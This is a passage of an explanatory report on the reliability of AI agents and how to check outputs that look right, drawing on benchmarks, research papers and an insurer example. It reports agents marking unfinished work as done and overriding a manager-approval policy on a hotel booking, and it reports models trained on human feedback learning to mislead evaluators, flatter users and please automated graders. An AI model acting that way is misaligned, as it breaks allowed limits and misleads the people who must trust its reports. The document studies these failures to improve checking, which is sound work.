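In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, twelve models made 121,680 runs and failed 79,853 of them. Of the failed runs, 67% looked complete, meaning that the agent's last message signalled that it had finished, it had used at least one tool that changes records, and its last tool response contained no explicit error. These failures made up 44% of all runs. Even if every successful run also looked complete, more than half of the complete-looking runs would have been failures. The twelve models passed only 34% of their runs overall, so this proportion should be lower for the strongest agents.

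In 43% of the failed runs, the agent made a change nobody had asked for (overuse), and in 25% it left out a required one (underuse). In 78%, it put a wrong value in a field. These categories overlap.

A traveller asked to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval under the company's policy. In 15 of 20 runs, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller that it was done. Everything it told the traveller was true, so the agent would have scored highly in a customer satisfaction survey despite breaking the policy.

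Averaged across models, about 80% of failures began when the agent did not recover from a tool error or a search that found nothing. Some agents carried on as if the step had worked and produced a false report.

Averages also hide how often an agent repeats its successes.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed at least once, of 507 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
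| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 succeeds every time on almost twice as many tasks. A manager who tried GPT-5.4 once on each task might see it succeed on a task that it fails every other week. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average slightly, to 67.2%, and succeeded all 20 times on the same number of tasks as Opus 5.

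*One Success Isn't Reliability*, the accompanying paper by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), compares the five kinds of work. Across 14 models, agents succeeded in 59% of runs on retail tasks but only 33% on car insurance. For two of the models, the paper reports a higher share of tasks passed all 20 times than Microsoft's counts give. It reports 17.6% for Kimi-K3, while Microsoft's count of 68 out of 507 tasks is 13.4%. All the tasks are synthetic and the customers are simulated and cooperative, so the results describe these workflows better than they predict error rates at a real insurer.

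### Work that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer wrongly assumes that every date puts the day first, and writes both the date reader and its tests. The tests might use 25/12/2026 and 14/02/2026, and the program would pass them because they contain the same assumption as the code. If one AI model writes both a program and its tests, it can likewise repeat a misunderstanding of the task in both.

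Several studies have measured this on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents repair real faults in open-source software and the project's tests decide whether a repair worked. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined repairs that had passed and found that 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests, only part of which the benchmark used. They also generated new tests to compare each repair with the human one, and 29.6% of the repairs behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, but the researchers inspected a sample of the differing repairs by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong.

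*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for the same benchmark and found 345 wrong repairs that the original tests had accepted. Correcting the scores changed the ranking of about a quarter of the entries on one of the leaderboards.

Software maintainers apply a stricter standard. In a 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, maintainers reviewed repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests and would have rejected about half. Some of those rejections were for poor style or breaking other code, so the result doesn't mean that half the repairs failed to fix the fault. All three studies used agents from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

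Vague instructions also cause wrong outputs that look right. Engineers at Microsoft had AI agents write most of the code for the company's product Copilot Cowork. They recall that a vague request produced code that looked reasonable on a quick read but did the wrong thing. They now write a specification first, including how they will know that the code works and what it must not break.

### Records trusted because the system produced them

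From 1999, the UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and software faults sometimes made that figure too high. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches then appeared to have lost or stolen money, and their contracts made them liable for shortfalls. *Evaluation Blindness* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 700. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, although the paper describes it as an AI system.

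The evidence for a theft was the difference between the cash in the branch and Horizon's figure, but a software fault would produce the same difference. The Post Office assumed Horizon's figure was correct, so it blamed every discrepancy on the sub-postmaster rather than the system. From 2000, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer had been working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. A sub-postmaster had little hope of getting that evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known faults. A High Court judge did not rule until 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

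Throughout this period, sub-postmasters in different parts of the country were reporting similar unexplained shortfalls, but many later testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having problems. Counting complaints by type could have revealed the pattern, which was not visible in any single account.

The insurer would create a similar loop if it recorded every hold as suspected fraud in the customer's history and the system used that history to judge the next claim. A customer whose American bill the date reader had once misread would look more suspicious with each claim because of the system's own earlier holds.

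### Why systems guess

Invented evidence and confident wrong answers share a cause in the way people score AI systems. Suppose the insurer's system cannot clearly read the amount on a smudged receipt and gives a 30% probability to £840. If its supplier scored it only on the share of amounts it got right, writing £840 would earn 0.3 marks on average, and passing the receipt to a clerk would earn none. A system trained or selected for its score would learn to write £840, and the figure would look the same in the file as one it had read clearly.

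Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c* and "I don't know" earns 0, the rule that set the insurer's threshold applies here too, and a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *c* / (1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, the penalty has to be

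*c* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and for *t* = 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 3, guessing £840 has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, so the system should ask the clerk. With no penalty the threshold is zero. For the same reason, models call tools they don't need when training never penalises a call.

Ranking two OpenAI models by accuracy favors the one that made nearly three times as many errors. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest.

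The incentive does not explain every invented answer. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model trained only to imitate text will make mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once in its training data, because nothing else in the data helps it tell the right date from a plausible one. A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is realistic, since a model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will still give it when the penalty is 3.

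### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly, using factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. In autumn 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

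A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the original version of the test with a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed since then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the fall to 11% or less among leading Google models is probably too large to be explained by the change in questions.

Other leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers account for 69% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The same calculation can be used to compare it with Gemini 4 Carbon per 1,000 questions.

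| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 585 |
| Wrong | 220 | 45 |
| Declined or partly right | 100 | 370 |
| Score with no penalty | 680 | 585 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 460 | 540 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 20 | 450 |

Claude gives more correct answers, but roughly one in four of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Claude, but the insurer should prefer Gemini if it had no way to check them. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Claude would score close to zero, though it might behave differently if told about the penalty.

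A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The test also covers only questions with short factual answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model would invent an invoice when writing a claims file.

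Some tests of longer work have also begun to penalise made-up information. In Artificial Analysis's benchmark of legal tasks, work that meets every marking criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Training on approval

Many language models learn partly from people's judgements of their answers. Suppose a person checking the answers approves every right one and 40% of the wrong ones. A model can get more approval by giving more right answers, or by making its wrong answers more like the wrong ones that get approved. When the task is hard, the second way may be easier to learn.

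In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved of more answers after the models were trained, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

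Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. They had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, to make consistent arguments for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people tried on them. The models were small by current standards, and people checked their answers under a time limit. With an hour for each answer, people would probably have caught more of the mistakes, but the insurer's two investigators have less than half an hour per claim.

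*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models trained this way are mistaken or indifferent to the truth. It compared what assistants told shoppers with the models' internal probabilities. After the models were trained on human feedback, users were 48% more satisfied, but the assistants' claims had become almost unrelated to those probabilities. This suggests that part of the problem is in what the models report, so giving them more knowledge would not be enough to fix it. The experiment used small models in simulated conversations.

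A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the measurements it had. The lack of a test was incidental in the terms of *Evaluation Blindness*, and OpenAI later said that it would add one.

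Models can learn to please an automatic grader in the same way. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement.

Rewarding results instead of impressions can make these errors less common. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks outside its benchmark and rewarded a run only if it passed the ThinkingBox checks, which in most cases use only the final records. After training, the model passed 107 benchmark tasks all 20 times, up from 38, and stopped changing the hotel booking without approval. The number of tasks it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, so the model became more consistent without becoming able to do more kinds of task.

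Microsoft acknowledges that such a reward trains a system only on what the checks cover. If the insurer trained its system with a program that checked the page and date of each cited invoice but not the amount, the reward would not depend on whether the amounts were right.

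## Checking outputs that look right

A check can catch an error only if it draws on something the error hasn't already affected. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, the chatbot that invented the citations was no use for checking them. In software testing, an oracle is whatever testers use to judge whether an output is right. For a wrong output that looks right, the best oracle is usually the one that depends least on the system's own statements about that output.

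### Types of check, from most to least independent

| Check | At the insurer | Cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the resulting state of the world | Look in the bank records for the payment | Access to the records, and a statement of what they should contain | Anything the records leave out |
| Compare with a source the system did not write | Telephone the garage about the invoice | Staff time and the garage's cooperation | Mistakes or lies in that source |
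| Recompute by another method | Have a separate program extract and compare the dates | Building and maintaining a second program | Bad input, and misunderstandings that both programs share |
| Prove a property formally | Prove that no file can cite a page that does not exist | Stating the property exactly, then proving it | Everything the property does not mention |
| Ask a second model | Have another model compare the file with the documents | Little per claim, plus time spent on false alarms | Misconceptions that both models share |
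| Ask a person to read the output | Have an investigator read the file | Minutes of her time | Any invention that reads well |

ThinkingBox inspects the state after an agent acts, which is how it found agents reporting unfinished work as done. Because this check comes after the action, it has to run on a copy of the records when the action is irreversible.

A person comes last in the table because she has only the system's account to read. Her check becomes much stronger if she also opens the documents, because she can then compare that account with a source the system did not write. A second model can also do little with the account alone, and its check improves in the same way when it has the documents.

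The insurer can have a program look up every cited page in every file, but telephoning garages might make sense only for large claims and a random sample of the rest.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose 5% of the insurer's files are wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. A checker that misses 10% of the wrong files lets five through, which is 0.5% of all files. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the system and so misses 60%, it lets through 30, or 3%.

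Errors that get past one checker are probably the hardest to catch, so a second checker may miss more of them than its overall miss rate suggests. If 50 of every 1,000 files are wrong and each checker alone misses 10% of the errors, the first checker leaves five wrong files. A second checker that is as good on those five as on the other 45 would reduce the errors to one in every 2,000 files (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10). But if it misses 60% of the five, three wrong files in every 1,000 still get through, six times the calculated rate.

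### Programs written independently

Engineers have tried to get independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system accepts the majority's output. The calculations behind this method assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

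Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They do not blame the specification.

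Voting would still have been useful. The paper's counts are enough to calculate how often a vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed.

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Average single version | 702 |
| Vote among three versions | At most 37 |
| Vote among three versions, if failures were independent | About 1 |

The vote removes about 95% of failures, which is a large improvement. A designer who assumed independence would expect it to remove 99.8%, and might use the system where 95% is not enough.

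Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating it. The original claim concerned only one small program, and the paper says the result may not extend to others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that for software on which lives depend, no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently, because the failure rates that matter are too low to measure.

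The question has come up again because language models write programs cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that *N* versions used to cost around *N* times as much as one, and that people are now experimenting with many programs written from a single specification. If one model writes them all, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Different language models often make the same mistake

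*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with related models, but also with accurate ones. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

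A majority vote can miss errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

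Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* forecasts have errors of similar size and a correlation of *r*, averaging them leaves this share of the error variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

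The share is 85% for three models with *r* = 0.77 and 47% for three people with *r* = 0.2, so consulting three models is not much better than consulting one.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful figure. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. The 87% figure measures something different, because it counts only cases where both models were wrong. A checker's miss rate also depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. If the second model were wrong in half of those cases, and then chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, it would miss about 44% of the first model's errors.

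The true miss rate is also likely to be higher than 9.6%, because that figure leaves out mistakes that Llama made only sometimes. A model might also accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced itself. The insurer could reduce that risk by having the second model read the documents and reach a decision before it receives the first model's file.

### Why asking again doesn't catch a consistent error

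A common way to detect invented answers is to ask the same model several times and distrust any answer that changes. This catches guesses, which are likely to differ each time, but misses errors that the model repeats. For example, the insurer's date reader would read 04/03 on the American bill as 4 March every time.

Tan and colleagues define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in 15 further attempts. They tested several ways of telling wrong answers from right ones, with separate test sets for self-consistent errors and for errors that varied. One method, semantic entropy, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

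Semantic entropy did worse than random in six of the eight tests on self-consistent errors. An error that never changes has no spread, so the signal is inverted and the error looks more trustworthy than a right answer that varies a little.

In the Qwen and Llama families that Tan and colleagues tested, larger models made fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating a question would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes. Asking a model whether its own answer was true detected self-consistent errors a little better than semantic entropy did, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.75.

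Bringing in a second model helped more. Tan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise errors from a model's internal state, then combined it with a probe of another model that had read the same answer. For one model's self-consistent errors on science questions, the results were:

| Second model used to check Qwen2.5-7B | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (same family, smaller) | 0.836 |
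| Llama3.2-3B (different family, smaller) | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family, larger) | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B (different family, larger) | 0.879 |

At both sizes, the model from the other family was a slightly better checker. The method needs labelled examples and access to both models' internal states, so the insurer couldn't use it with a model it reaches only through a supplier's website.

### Giving the checker a rule

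A model checks outputs much better when it knows what to check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults that make a program break its own rules, usually without a failure that an automatic tool would notice. The researchers took 21 such faults from the history of four open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how many Claude Mythos 5 found with each method.

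| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when also given the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue step by step that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many paths through the program at once | 0 | 13 in the model's review, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

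Fuzzing normally uses crashes as its oracle, so it is poorly suited to programs that run smoothly but return the wrong result. The first two rows matter more for the insurer. Instructing the model to "Check that page 4 contains an invoice with the date given in the file" is more precise than "Look for mistakes in this file" because it specifies what counts as a mistake. The insurer already has such rules in its description of the intended function.

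### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every input within its stated limits, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. Proofs were rare in ordinary software because they took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

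The researchers started from 239 existing test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library. Claude had to prove that each compiled program would finish normally for any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The small program at the core of the proof assistant Rocq then checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this arrangement suits language models well. An invented step does no harm because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

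The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the parts of each library that the 239 programs use.
- It assumes a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of one type of processor, with Linux and a fixed amount of memory.
- Some of the code changed first, because Claude patched bugs that it found along the way.
- It does not establish that a library's results are right, except where the test program itself checks them.

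A date reader that turned 3 April into 4 March without crashing could satisfy the whole guarantee. The insurer could ask for a stronger property, but somebody has to write it. If that is the programmer who believed that every bill puts the day first, Claude could prove that the program always reads the first number as the day, and the program would still misread the date on the American bill.

A proof of a model's output must describe the program that actually runs. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators built FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that the system exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise that all three match, so somebody has to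 compare them by hand. FlashProve also establishes only where a reply came from, so a false reply can have a valid proof.

Programs that check proofs can have faults too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, and that its checker has been written in several programming languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to rely on multiple versions alone. The reviewers had a better safeguard because two of the checkers that accepted the proof come with their own proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm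 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The reviewers also confirmed that the code stated the right theorem, which a proof checker cannot do.

The insurer can't realistically prove how the language model itself will behave, but it could prove that a small program blocks every file that cites a nonexistent page. A file could still pass if it cites a real page that doesn't support what it says, such as a photograph of a bumper.

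### How many errors human reviewers catch

People who review a system's outputs catch fewer errors than one might expect. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw only the system's advice rejected an estimated 40% of the wrong advice, and those who also saw explanations rejected about 37%. Random guessing would have rejected half. These rough estimates come from multiplying people's accuracy before advice by their relative self-reliance (0.555 × 0.719 for the advice-only group), and they assume that people's first answers were equally good on every kind of review.

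The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers did much better, giving the right answer 73% of the time when the aid was wrong. People can spot a camouflaged soldier reasonably well unaided, but most can barely tell a fake hotel review from a genuine one. A reviewer's detection rate therefore depends on whether she could have done the task herself, as well as on how carefully she reads. It also depends on how much time she has, and time was short in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

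Human checking is also slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had used AI to find more than 29,000 possible security flaws in other people's software, but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Some of the checking falls to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 of the first 34 he analysed did not describe security flaws.

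### Planting errors to measure a checker

The insurer can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose a manager alters 40 files, changing a date in one and a page number in another, and mixes them in with the rest. The reviewers find 24 of the 40 planted errors, or 60%. They also find 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the files contained about 50 of them (30 / 0.60), and the reviewers missed about 20.

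With only 40 planted errors, chance alone means the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. The number of missed errors would then be between about 11 and 37.

The larger uncertainty is whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The reviewers found 30 real errors, but the number they missed depends on the share of real errors they detect.

| Share of real errors caught | Real errors in total | Missed |
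|---|---|---|
| 90% (planted errors are harder) | 33 | 3 |
| 60% (equally hard) | 50 | 20 |
| 30% (planted errors are easier) | 100 | 70 |

Planted errors will often be easier to catch than real ones, because people plant the kinds of mistake they already know about, and checkers tend to be good at catching those. SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025) describes tests of AI code reviewers from 2023 and 2024. The reviewers caught 96% of one common type of error in the programming language C but missed more than 20% of C errors overall. A manager who planted only the common type would have concluded that the reviewers caught nearly all C errors.

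A model may also have seen the planted error before. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers asked nine models about the 21 faults without providing the code, and 12 of the faults were recognised by at least one model. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 10 of those 12 in the code but only 5 of the other 9. The groups are small and may differ in difficulty, but a test made of well-known errors probably overstates the checker's ability.

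The most useful errors to plant in reviewers' files are copies of ones that earlier reviews missed and a complaint or audit later revealed. Someone other than the designer of the check should choose them, and the manager needs a list of the altered files so that none reaches a customer. Reviewers should also get files known to be correct, as in a test with matched pairs.

Two reviewers can provide a second estimate without planting errors. Suppose they check the same files separately, and one finds 30 real errors and the other 25, with 15 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which again gives a total of about 50. This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If both miss the same difficult ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

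### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can reduce wrong outputs by passing doubtful cases to a person, which researchers call abstention. To do this, it needs a confidence score that separates right outputs from wrong ones. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right, so that about 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. For example, an insurer could check its system's calibration on 1,000 receipts whose amounts it already knows.

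| System's confidence | Receipts | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 700 | 693 |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 176 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 60 |

If the system answers every time, it makes 71 errors. If it passes the bottom 100 receipts to a clerk, 31 errors remain among 900 readings, or 3.4%. If it answers only above 95%, it makes 7 errors in 700, or 1%, and the clerk has 300 receipts to read.

These results describe one sample. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for new cases, using a sample of known cases that played no part in training:

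1. The insurer takes 99 receipts and records the probability that the system gave to the true amount on each.
2. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and notes the 90th. Suppose it is 25%.
3. For each new receipt, the system lists every amount to which it gives a probability of at least 25%.

The list will include the true amount at least 90% of the time, because the new receipt is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking and the list leaves out the true amount only if the receipt falls in one of the last ten. For *n* known cases and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the cut-off is at place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

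On a clear receipt, the list might contain only £120, and the system can go ahead. If the receipt is smudged and the system gives £840 a probability of 30% and £340 a probability of 28%, the list contains both amounts, so the receipt goes to the clerk. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the lists may then be too long to be useful.

The main condition is that new receipts come from the same mix as the 99, in no special order. A new scanner could violate this condition, and so could fraudsters who learn which receipts get through. The 90% is an average over all receipts and all the samples the insurer might have drawn. If a tenth of receipts are foreign, the system could include the true amount for 95% of domestic receipts but only 45% of foreign ones and still average 90%.

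The 90% guarantee covers all receipts, so fewer than 90% of the automatic readings may be right. If 700 of 1,000 receipts produce a single amount and are read automatically, and all 100 permitted misses fall among them, about 14% of the automatic readings are wrong.

The insurer can limit the wrong readings that get through by applying the same reasoning to known errors. It ranks 99 known wrong readings from lowest to highest confidence and accepts a new reading only if its confidence is above that of the 95th. A new wrong reading then has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, provided it resembles the old ones. If the system is often confidently wrong, the threshold will be so high that nearly every receipt goes to the clerk.

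## Searching for failures before release: red-teaming and stress tests

Before release, the insurer can red-team the system by giving it claims chosen to make it write a wrong file. It can also stress-test the system by making the working conditions worse, for example with blurred scans or a database that doesn't respond. One example is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but showing that it is rare takes far more tests, and testing alone can almost never show that it is impossible.

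### Turning the failure table into tests

Each row of the failure table is a guess about what could go wrong. The analyst turns it into a hypothesis by specifying the inputs and the wrong output they are expected to produce.

| Kind | Hypothesis | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Adding a contradiction to a valid claim makes it look safer | The suspicion score falls |
| Overuse | The system holds valid claims with American dates | A hold on a claim that two investigators have confirmed as valid |
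| Underuse | The system misses contradictions after the first invoice | Payment of a claim whose second invoice contradicts the customer |
| Wrong output that looks right | The system cites evidence that isn't there | The cited page does not contain the stated fact |

The team should agree on the last column before testing starts. Suppose a file describes a real invoice correctly but cites page 5 when the invoice is on page 4. A tester hoping to find failures will probably count this as a failure, while a manager hoping to release the system next week probably won't.

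Engineers who test aircraft and cars often write the definition of failure in formal logic so that a program can apply it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The insurer's rule about citations is nearly as easy to check, but deciding whether a document contradicts a customer's account takes judgement.

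The insurer also has to choose who searches for failures. Claims investigators know what a forged invoice looks like and which mistakes would hurt a customer most, but they may share the designers' assumptions. For example, staff who all write the day before the month could miss the date fault, which an American visitor might find in an afternoon. An automated test program can try thousands of claims overnight, but it varies only the details someone has set it to vary. An insurer that already uses its own staff would probably gain more from adding a few outsiders than from using a larger test program.

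The team should log every attempt, including those that found nothing. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether six false files came from ten attempts or 6,000, or whether a hypothesis survived 300 attempts or was never tested. Each entry needs the hypothesis, the input, the system version, the number of runs and the result.

Testers add any new failure mode to the table with its cause, effect and control, and rerun the claim that exposed it after every change. Microsoft expanded its catalogue of agent failures in this way after a year of red-teaming. It advises teams to ask whether each failure can occur in their own system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it.

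### Which technique suits which failure

| Technique | Example at the insurer | Failures it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | The same claim with its pages in a different order | Inversion, overuse and underuse |
| Edge cases | Treatment on the day the policy began | Overuse and underuse |
| Degraded inputs and tools | A blurred receipt, or a claims history that won't load | Wrong outputs that look right |
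| Long task sequences | A hold for a missing receipt, followed by the receipt | Actions continued too long, and unfinished tasks reported as done |
| Repeated runs | The same claim 20 times | Invented details that vary from run to run |
| Automated search | A program that alters claims until one fails | Any failure that a program can recognise |

**Metamorphic testing** compares a system's outputs on paired inputs. Testers change an input in a way that should either move the output in a known direction, as in the tests for inversion, or leave it unchanged. This lets them find errors without knowing the right answer. Suppose the insurer runs 500 claims twice, the second time with the pages in reverse order, and 15 decisions switch between hold and payment. The same claim can't deserve both, so at least 15 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong.

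The insurer should also run the 500 claims twice with no change. If 12 decisions differ anyway, page order has little to do with the problem. Changing only the customer's region would test whether the system treats some areas more harshly than others. But paired inputs miss any error that affects both versions equally. The system would misread the American bill whatever the page order, so it would pass the test.

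**Edge cases** lie at the limits of a rule or of the operating conditions, such as a claim dated 29 February, one for exactly the maximum amount, or one with 400 pages of documents. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately but made mistakes on some of the same awkward cases, which suggests that a few well-chosen edge cases can reveal faults that many ordinary ones don't.

**Degraded inputs and tools.** In Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests, most failures began when an agent did not recover from a tool error or an empty search. A tester at the insurer could disconnect the customer's claims history and check whether the file lists the history as unavailable or shows no previous claims. An investigator would have no reason to question the second entry.

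Making the input worse in small steps helps reveal failures. Suppose the system starts misreading receipts when the resolution falls below 150 dots per inch, but passes them to a clerk only below 100. Between those two resolutions, the insurer gets plausible wrong amounts and no warning. A test that used only very clear and very blurred receipts would miss this.

Some failures appear only over a sequence of steps. A test can reveal that a hold fails to end when a receipt arrives only if it includes both the hold and the receipt. Small error rates also build up, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 independent steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Microsoft's red team found chains of actions in which no single step clearly needed a person's review but the combined result did. Tests of the language model alone will not reveal such chains.

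### Repeating easy questions

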